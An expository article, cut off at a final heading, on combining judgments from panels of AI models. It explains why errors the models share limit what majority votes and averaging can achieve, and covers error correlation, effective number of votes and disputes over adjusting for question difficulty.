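# Combining judgments from several AI systems without hiding the errors they share

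## What combining judgments can and cannot correct

Combining the judgments of several AI models means asking each one the same question and turning the answers into one verdict, score or probability. People do this to forecast events, grade text, review code and screen answers for harm. The models that answer form a panel. The aggregator, which can be a formula, a fitted statistical rule or another language model, combines their answers into one.

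*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical panel of five models: Grok 4, GPT-5, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with extra training on forecasting questions. Each gave probabilities on 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. One question asked whether Haley Stevens would announce a run for the US Senate in Michigan before May 1, 2025. The answer was yes. Suppose the five models had put the chance at 20%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 40% (invented numbers). The forecasts would be close together, with an average of 30%, and someone who saw only them would have no reason to suspect that all five models favored the wrong answer.

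Some products already combine judgments from several models. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* runs code reviews across several providers' models and sorts the feedback by where the models agree. Perplexity, the AI search company, has a feature that sends a query to three models and uses a "synthesizer" to merge the results. Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* advertises this as giving a "higher-confidence answer". Whether the extra confidence is justified depends on whether the models make mistakes independently or tend to make the same ones.

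### Votes, probabilities and reasons

The simplest output from a panel is a set of votes, such as harmful or harmless. Votes are easy to count, but five models that are 55% confident cast the same votes as five that are 99% confident. Probabilities preserve that difference. Written reasons preserve even more information, and may show that all five models relied on a single news article.

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

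*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the prediction market Polymarket. When several copies of one model all read the same documents, they anchored on the same misleading one, and their forecast scored 0.46, where lower is better. That is much worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored. When the researchers gave the copies different documents, one copy kept an independent reading, its cited argument corrected the others, and the score fell to 0.07. This is a single question picked to illustrate the method. Better evidence comes from a separate set of 231 questions, on which the full method beat the strongest alternative by a more modest 18%.

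A model is calibrated if, over many forecasts, events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. If it says 80% a hundred times and only 60 of the events happen, it is overconfident. Li and colleagues found this overconfidence on the "yes" side, and their aggregator pulls any average above 30% halfway back to 30%. Calibration alone isn't worth much, though. If 30% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

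Log odds express a probability p as the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. The scale spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, so going from 50% to 51% is a step of 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.70. The larger step seems right because going from 98% to 99% halves the chance of being wrong. Several methods of pooling probabilities use this scale.

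### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The case for using a panel goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

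If five voters are each independently right 70% of the time, the probability that exactly three are right is 30.9%, that exactly four are right is 36.0%, and that all five are right is 16.8%. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for a single voter.

Independence, the condition that fails, requires that one voter's mistake not make anyone else's more or less likely. Voters can violate it without ever talking to each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but doesn't remove common causes, such as evidence that every voter has seen or concepts that every voter has learned. Language models that have never communicated may still have learned from much the same text.

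*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which three models (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) made calls on stocks. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. The 64.9% figure implies that each model alone was right about 60% of the time, so taking the majority did not improve accuracy. The error correlation, the degree to which two models are wrong on the same cases, was 0.96, where 1 means they are always wrong together.

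Applying the theorem separately to each kind of question does not rescue it, according to the encyclopedia. Errors may be independent within a kind, but some kinds of question are misleading, and on those the voters are more often wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other premise. Suppose each of five models is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, with independent errors inside each group. Each model is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is right 97.3% of the time on the ordinary questions and 0.9% of the time on the misleading ones, or 78.0% overall, compared with 83.7% if errors were independent across all questions. Adding more models pushes the total toward 80% but never past it, because the majority becomes even more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions.

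### The part of the error that averaging leaves alone

The same thing happens with scores and probabilities. Write each model's report as the truth plus two errors, one common to the whole panel and one of the model's own. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the result for the case where the models' own errors are independent of each other and of the common one, and all equally large:

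variance of the average's error = variance of the common part + (variance of the own part ÷ number of models)

Averaging the judgments of several models reduces their independent errors but not the error they share. Suppose quality is scored from 0 to 1 and each kind of error has a variance of 0.04. The total error variance is then 0.08 for one model, 0.048 for the average of five, and 0.0404 for the average of a hundred. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.04, the variance of the shared error.

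A panel can therefore become steadier without becoming much more accurate. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) uses a similar model in log odds for twelve judges with very similar training, whose lasting biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging cuts their chance variation to 0.29 of one judge's. For bias alone, the effective number of votes is about 1.1, meaning that averaging the twelve removes bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. These figures are calculated from chosen parameters, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact values.

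In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models play survey respondents from 12 countries on 60 questions, and compared their answers with those of real respondents. About 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models. Averaging can't remove this shared error, but Zerhoudi reduced it using human data. For each answer option, Zerhoudi used the human data from seven countries to estimate how far off the panel was, then subtracted that amount from the panel's estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the error worse, so the gain came from knowing the specific mistake. The models disagreed exactly as much as before, because subtracting the same amount from every model's estimate leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

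Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores alone are not enough to identify the error its models share. If five models give an answer an average quality score of 0.3, the true quality may be 0.3 with no shared error, or 0.8 with a shared error of −0.5, and the five scores would be the same in either case. Telling the two cases apart requires either outside information, such as labelled cases (past questions whose right answers come from a source other than the panel), or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

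### Error equals average error minus spread

Disagreement does have an exact relation to accuracy, which Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived in the 1990s for groups of neural networks. For squared error, and so for the Brier score:

error of the average = average error of the members − spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the reports from their mean. In the Michigan example, the reports were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the event happened. The individual Brier scores are 0.64, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.494. The mean report is 0.3, and two of the five reports are 0.1 away from it, so the spread is 0.02 ÷ 5 = 0.004. The pooled forecast scores 0.494 − 0.004 = 0.490, which is less than one percent better than the average individual score.

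A panel with real disagreement does better. If the reports had been 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average error would be 0.220, the spread 0.060 and the pooled error 0.160.

Since the spread is never negative, the average always does at least as well as the typical member. But it can do worse than the best member, as in the second panel, where the model that said 0.9 scored 0.01. A majority vote can also do worse than the best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label how one sentence relates to another (it follows, it contradicts, or neither). On one of three datasets, the majority was right 77.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone was right 84.2% of the time.

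The identity also doesn't justify trusting a panel because its members agree. If the event had not happened in the first panel's case, the average error would be 0.094 and the pooled error 0.090, but the spread would still be 0.004. The spread is the same whether the panel is nearly right or badly wrong. As Krogh and Vedelsby noted, a wide spread guarantees that the members' average error is at least as large as the spread, but a narrow spread doesn't guarantee a small error.

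### What counts as a shared blind spot

A shared blind spot is a kind of case that most or all members of the panel get wrong in the same way. Both parts of this definition are needed to distinguish shared blind spots from other panel failures, some of which are much less serious.

A hard question usually leaves traces. The models' probabilities drift toward the middle, or their wrong answers scatter. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, separates the two situations by measuring how often models that err land on the same wrong answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the most common answer among four models was right only 37% of the time. Yet all four agreed on one wrong answer in just 3% of the questions, or six of them. Most of the panel's failures there came with visible disagreement. (Yes-or-no questions don't allow this test, since there is only one way to be wrong. One has to look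 at the stated probabilities, and at whether similar cases go wrong in the same direction.)

Panels are good at removing quirks, the errors specific to one model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of eight model settings on 2,925 questions. About half of the questions (1,489) were missed by at least one setting, but only ten were missed by all eight.

Those ten could, in principle, be rare errors, odd cases that everyone happens to get wrong and that don't help predict the next error. A blind spot, by contrast, produces a wrong answer nearly every time a certain kind of question comes up, though such questions may be a tiny share of the total. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which tested four models on facts about the world's writing systems, gives the clearest example. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 items, and 75 of those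 were about whether people use the script for religion. The models answered yes on all 75 when the correct answer was no, so anyone who knows this pattern can guess how the panel will go wrong on the next obscure script.

Kohli's nine judges show a similar bias. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In about half of these joint mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. Item difficulty, measured by how much human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have achieved if the judges had erred independently.

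An apparent shared error may also be a mistake in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence, and it lists flawed questions and shared misconceptions among the possible causes. The sample was small (12 shared wrong answers in one comparison), but the possibility is worth checking, which requires someone to read the cases.

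In safety screening, the worst outcome is a joint miss, where every member passes a harmful or false case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this risk for two checkers, one that wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and one that wrongly accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false claims. If the weaker checker shares every error of the stronger one, both accept 5%, which is ten times as many, although each checker's own error rate is unchanged.

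### Three families of aggregator

An opinion pool combines the panel's probabilities with a fixed formula, such as a plain average. A fitted aggregator learns its weights from labelled cases. An LLM aggregator is a large language model that reads the panel's answers, often with the reasons for them, and writes the combined judgment.

Methods of combining judgments differ in what they could do about a shared error, at least in principle. An average of 20%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 40% lies between 20% and 40% whatever the weights. Selection has a similar limit. Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that neither a vote nor a router that picks one model per question can be right where every model is wrong. In that study, all 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics questions. A fitted aggregator can move the answer outside the panel's range if its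 labelled cases include the mistake, and Zerhoudi's subtraction is about the simplest version of this. An LLM aggregator can write an answer that nobody on the panel gave, but it may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

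## Measuring whether the models err together

Anyone who has labelled cases can measure how much a panel's errors overlap before relying on its verdicts. Put all the questions to every model, mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and compute the correlation between the marks for every pair of models. For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, the correlation is

r = (share of cases both get wrong − e₁e₂) ÷ √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

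Suppose two models are each wrong on 30 of 100 cases. If they erred independently, both would be wrong on about 9 cases (30% of 30%), and the correlation between their errors would be zero. If both are wrong on 17, the correlation is (0.17 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 = 0.38. If they miss exactly the same 30 cases, the correlation is 1.

### From correlations to votes

It is hard to tell from a correlation of 0.38 how much a panel is worth. The effective number of votes is easier to interpret. Take k models whose errors all have variance v, with a correlation of r between every pair. The error of their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent models would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

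effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The k models count as k votes when r is 0 and as one vote when r is 1. In practice the correlation varies between pairs, so r is the mean of the pairwise correlations. Nine models with a mean correlation of 0.391 count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At the same mean correlation, five models would count as 1.95 votes and twenty as 2.37. Adding more models can never raise the number above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here.

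The idea of an equivalent number of independent experts goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They studied a decision maker who consults several experts whose errors are correlated. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they calculated how uncertain the decision maker would remain, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty. They called the upper bounds on this number "remarkably low". Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview people in clusters, since neighbors tend to give similar answers. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* later brought the idea into machine learning and argued for training procedures that produce relatively independent experts.

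### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli applied the formula to the nine judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. He used 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three were language-inference datasets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI) in which 100 people had labelled each item. In the fourth, RewardBench, the task is to pick the better of two responses.

To measure how much the overlap in errors hurt the majority vote, Kohli simulated judges that erred independently. For each real judge, Kohli tabulated how often it gave each label when the right label was, say, "contradiction", with separate tables for items on which the human annotators mostly agreed, partly agreed or disagreed. For each item, the simulation drew every judge's vote at random from that judge's matching table and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated judges had the same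 strengths and weaknesses as the real ones, but their errors overlapped only as much as human disagreement could explain.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine, % right | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Simulated independent judges, % right | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
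| Best single judge, % right | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Effective votes of ten people | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | – |

The real panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points below the simulated one on the three inference datasets, and about 7 points below it on RewardBench. The best single judge tied with the panel on MNLI and beat it on every other dataset. That comparison slightly favors the single judge, because Kohli identified the best one from the same answers. The best judge also varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on SNLI, so someone choosing in advance could easily have picked the wrong one.

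The effective number of votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' sampling more random. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered it to 1.93, so using models from different families did not make their errors independent.

Reweighting the votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items, and tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Their largest improvement was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene made the panel worse. A third method, which sets the weights using the correlations, closed 21% of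 the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI, and Kohli set it aside as unstable.

The human figures in the last row are roughly twice the models', but they make people look better than they are. Kohli got them by drawing ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100, which removes every link between annotators except the ambiguity of the item. The same pool also defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people share doesn't count as a mistake.

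### When the answer key is wrong

The "right answer" on the inference datasets is the label that the most annotators chose, which is sometimes a weak standard. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges missed, no label had the support of even half the annotators. Across the 51, an average of 35% of the annotators agreed with the panel's supposedly wrong answer. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

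A small share of wrong labels can make independent models look correlated. Suppose nine models answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, each is right 90% of the time, and 3% of the answer key is wrong. On the mislabelled questions, most of the models answer correctly and are marked wrong. The measured correlation between their errors is then 0.17, which makes the nine models appear to be worth only 3.8 independent votes.

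Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. On 160 questions, all 37 models were wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and in six of those seven the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one correct answer. These seven were the most extreme cases, and Bradley thinks the answer key is fine for most of the other questions.

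### Why a mean correlation misses rare joint failures

Kohli's estimates of the mean correlation stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so measuring it doesn't take an enormous test set. Measuring how often the whole panel fails at once is harder, and that rate can't be calculated from the pairwise correlations. Chen proves that panels of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models fail together.

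Three models are enough to see why. Suppose each is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of the cases, so every correlation is zero and the effective number of votes is three. Here are two ways this could happen:

- On a quarter of the cases nobody is wrong, and on each of the other quarters a different pair is wrong. The three models never fail together, but the majority is wrong 75% of the time.
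- On a quarter of the cases all three are wrong, and on each of the other quarters a different single model is wrong. The majority is wrong only 25% of the time, but every one of its failures is unanimous.

The correlations alone do not distinguish these panels. In safety screening, though, only the panel that fails unanimously would produce joint misses.

The same problem appears in real data. The 5.2% of competition mathematics questions that all 67 of Chen's models missed amounts to 17 questions out of 330. Chen fitted a standard statistical model in which each language model has a hidden score on every question and fails when the score drops below a threshold. With the hidden scores correlated so as to match how often each pair failed together, the predicted rate of total failure was 2.3%, less than half the real one. A simpler version with a single common correlation predicted 2.1%.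 That version was accurate for pairs and got steadily worse as the panel grew. (The correlation between hidden scores, 0.78, is not the correlation between the 0s and 1s, which was 0.53. An earlier version of Chen's analysis mixed them up and made the excess look thirty-two-fold.)

So the rate of total failure has to be estimated by counting failures, and the counts are small. With 17 failures in 330 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen found no total failures among 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate there could still be nearly 3%.

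Question format also affects how often all the models fail on the same question. Chen took 79 of the science questions, removed the answer options and asked for free responses. All the models failed the same ten questions, whereas at least one model had answered each of the 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. Guessing probably explains part of the difference, since with four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right letter by chance. If a panel will write free-text verdicts, its errors should therefore be measured on free-text questions.

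The effective number of votes describes the precision of an average, so putting it into Condorcet's theorem does not reliably give the accuracy of a majority vote. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose that all the models copy one common answer with probability 0.391 and otherwise answer independently, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.391. If each model is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine models is right 82% of the time, and a majority vote of 99 is right 88% of the time. The effective number of votes rises only from 2.18 with nine models to 2.52 with 99. A majority of three independent voters would be right 78% of the time, so both panels do better than their effective numbers suggest. A majority vote can also do worse than its effective number suggests, depending on how the errors cluster.

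### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Many reports give a simpler figure, the share of cases on which two models agree. That figure rises as the models become more accurate, even if their errors are independent. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both will be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency:

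error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement in the example is 82%. If the two models actually agree on 90% of the cases, their error consistency is 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the error correlation r.

Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one model said B and the other said D. This matters for a panel that votes on multiple-choice questions, because wrong answers often outvote the right one when they are identical but rarely do when they are scattered. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both erred gave the same answer 60% of the time. Error consistency also ignores confidence. Two models that put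 the chance of "yes" at 49% and 51% count as disagreeing, while two that put it at 51% and 99% count as agreeing.

Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), fixes both problems. It replaces observed agreement with the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its stated probabilities. That probability is 0.50 for the first pair above and 0.51 for the second, so CAPA treats them as almost equally similar. CAPA calculates chance agreement for two independent models with the same average probabilities on the right option as the real pair, and the rest spread evenly over the wrong options. The result lies between −1 and 1, and zero means no more agreement than chance would produce.

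None of these measures corrects for the difficulty of the questions. If some questions are easy for all models and others are hard for all models, two models will score well above zero even if they share no particular flaw. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured overlap comes from question difficulty.

### The dispute over difficulty

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) examines whether question difficulty explains joint failures, using existing results for 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498. Zinner then fitted an item response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. Once these were accounted for, the median remaining correlation between models was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most of the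 joint failure is consistent with shared difficulty.

CAPA and a residual correlation are different measures, so 0.498 and −0.018 are not on the same scale. Only 4.18% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare. When Zinner put 1,500 new questions to a fixed panel of ten models, a small dependence between models of different families remained after the adjustment (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093).

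The bigger problem is that the difficulty estimates come only from how many models got each question wrong. If every model has learned the same falsehood, the questions that touch on it will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the shared error from the measurement.

Adjusting for item difficulty can hide shared errors when difficulty is estimated from the same models, especially in a small panel. Suppose an item's difficulty is the share of nine models that miss it, and we subtract that share from each model's score, which is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The nine remainders on each item then add up to zero, which forces the average correlation between them to about −1/8, whether the models' errors were independent or nearly identical. This effect nearly disappears with hundreds of models, and item response models are less crude than subtraction, but a false belief shared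 by hundreds of models still looks like difficulty.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) treat this question most carefully in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, and their experiments support both sides. First, they reanalyzed two large collections of test results, covering 72 and 451 models, and accounted for the difficulty of each item. Much of the excess correlation that earlier researchers reported disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. These results agree with Zinner.

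The researchers then used the same method with different sets of models. When they fitted difficulty using only OpenAI's models, those models appeared to have almost no excess correlation, even though they probably share a good deal of their design and training. With no other models for comparison, the method had attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. Correlation among the OpenAI models emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. The same thing happened with 40 random forests (a much simpler kind of model) trained to predict people's incomes, which looked unrelated when fitted by themselves and similar only when fitted alongside models of other types.

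Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of joint errors can look independent if the items are described in enough detail. In the extreme, an item's "type" could be the list of models that get it wrong. So there is no neutral amount of difficulty to subtract. They advise choosing a varied set of models, deciding on theoretical grounds which shared variation to treat as expected, and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable choices. In the larger of their two collections, models clustered by developer rather than by strengths, which suggests real shared errors. The smaller collection was too uniform to tell.

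A better approach is to estimate each item's difficulty without using the models, for example from disagreement among human annotators. Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much people disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. This preserves whatever correlation human disagreement accounts for and removes the rest. The mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so human disagreement did not explain most of the overlap. It is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since some questions are clear to people but hard for every model. But those questions belong in the measurement when the goal is to find shared blind spots.

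### Why joint failures matter whatever their cause

For a person deciding how far to trust a panel, much of this dispute is beside the point. Engineers ran into the same issue in the 1980s, when they hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions written independently will still fail together unless every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the result for two versions:

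chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful posts, and their errors on any given post are independent. If every harmful post is equally easy to miss, 1% of them get past both filters. Now suppose that 90% of the posts are blatant and each filter misses 2% of those, while the other 10% are disguised and each filter misses 82% of those. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but 6.8% of harmful posts get past both, nearly seven times as many as before. A perfect adjustment for difficulty would leave a correlation of zero between the filters' errors, so the adjusted correlation would not reveal this increase.

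Eckhardt and Lee define the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. This definition counts a misconception that most programmers have as a form of difficulty, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. They also doubt that a single correlation coefficient could capture how the chance of joint failure varies across inputs.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that a model's answers to the same question shared most of their error. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and grouped them into teams of up to thirty answers from the same model. The average error on each question made up about 91% of the total variance. Once they allowed for it, the errors within a team were essentially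 uncorrelated. Thirty answers from the same model carried about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them cut the error by a median of 1.7%. Without a common bias on each question, averaging would have cut it by 74% to 79%. Thirty answers from different models would have been equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič say they can't identify the cause, which could be similar training text, the way the questions were built or errors in the answer key, though an audit suggested that the key was not the main source.

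The raw overlap is therefore the right number for deciding how much to trust a panel's verdict, provided the labelled cases resemble the ones the panel will see. If hard cases are much more or less common in the test set than in real use, the measured correlation will not carry over.

The fix for shared errors depends on their cause. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a famous 1986 software experiment with AI coding agents in place of the student programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. An ambiguous specification needs to be rewritten, and switching to different models may do little. Voting still reduced the average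 number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

If the problem comes from the models, using different models may help, in principle a lot. Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of the 1985 theory to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

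## Choosing which models to ask

A panel gains most from models that get different questions wrong. Its builder usually can't tell in advance which models those are, so it helps to know what tends to cause shared errors.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues studied this with three collections of answers. They had 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models rating how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The 60% agreement between models that both err comes from HELM. Each question there has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 12.7% by chance. (Chance is a low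 bar, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.)

Two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers more often than otherwise similar models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models.

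That is a problem for anyone who builds a panel from the best models available, but mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the effect. As models improve, these mistakes account for more of the apparent joint errors. If the key is wrong on 3% of the questions in a four-option test, and models otherwise err independently and at random, two models that are right 60% of the time would seem to agree on 36% of their joint errors, and two that are right 90% of the time would seem to agree on 73%.

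Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. In Chen's tests of 15 models, the mean error correlation on a mix of easier questions was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On harder questions, it was 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs.

Gorbett and colleagues show that lowering the correlation between checkers' errors may not prevent many joint misses. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to classify claims as true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The share depends on each checker's error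 rate and on the correlation. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, both accept 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each error rate to 7% instead reduces it to 2.8%.

Overlapping training text is the obvious explanation when models from different companies make similar errors, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, the four models' deviations from the historical record correlated at 0.90 or more for every pair, which is consistent with a common source. But the study covers one narrow topic and doesn't trace the errors to any particular text.

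*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. All three models leaned toward "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but doesn't separate their effects. The 0.77 correlation overstates how much bias the models share, because an unpredictable event surprises every forecaster at once. Two forecasters who say 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors even though neither has learned anything false.

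The panel's builder also controls what the models read, which is another cause of shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern linking one model's errors across questions when each answer was drawn independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Shared documents can have a similar effect. In Li and colleagues' study, the copies all anchored on one misleading article. Using models from different companies doesn't help much if they all read the same bad summary.

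### Spending five forecasts

Aitchison and colleagues compared every way to divide a budget of five forecasts per question among five models, with at most three forecasts from any one model. They scored each of the 101 possible divisions on all 113 questions, using a scale on which a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The highest-scoring division took two forecasts from the fine-tuned open model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5.

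To measure each model's contribution, the researchers removed it and looked for the best mix of the rest. Removing Grok 4 worsened the result by about 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the fine-tuned model and less than 0.1 for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 was therefore the hardest to replace, although it ranked third when forecasting alone. Its forecasts differed more from the others, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that one could largely replace the other. Mixing those two gained at most 0.6 points over the better of them, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7.

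These differences are small for a test of 113 questions. If one mix gives a 40% chance to an event that happens and another gives it 10%, that question alone separates their average scores by 1.8 points, which is more than the score drops when Grok 4 is removed. The researchers report no confidence intervals. They also chose the best mix on the same questions they used to score it, so some of its lead is probably luck. They consider the ranking of the models' contributions more reliable than the exact sizes, but even the ranking could change with another set of questions. They also gathered the background research in advance and put it into fixed prompts, so the result may not apply to models that search for their own evidence.

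Searching through many combinations of models can make odd ones look good. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, the best five-model vote scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%, a difference of nine questions out of 359. The winning five included a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which may have contributed useful votes or may have been right by luck on a few close questions. The researchers treat the gain as an upper limit because they chose the panel using the same test questions.

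### Choosing by added information

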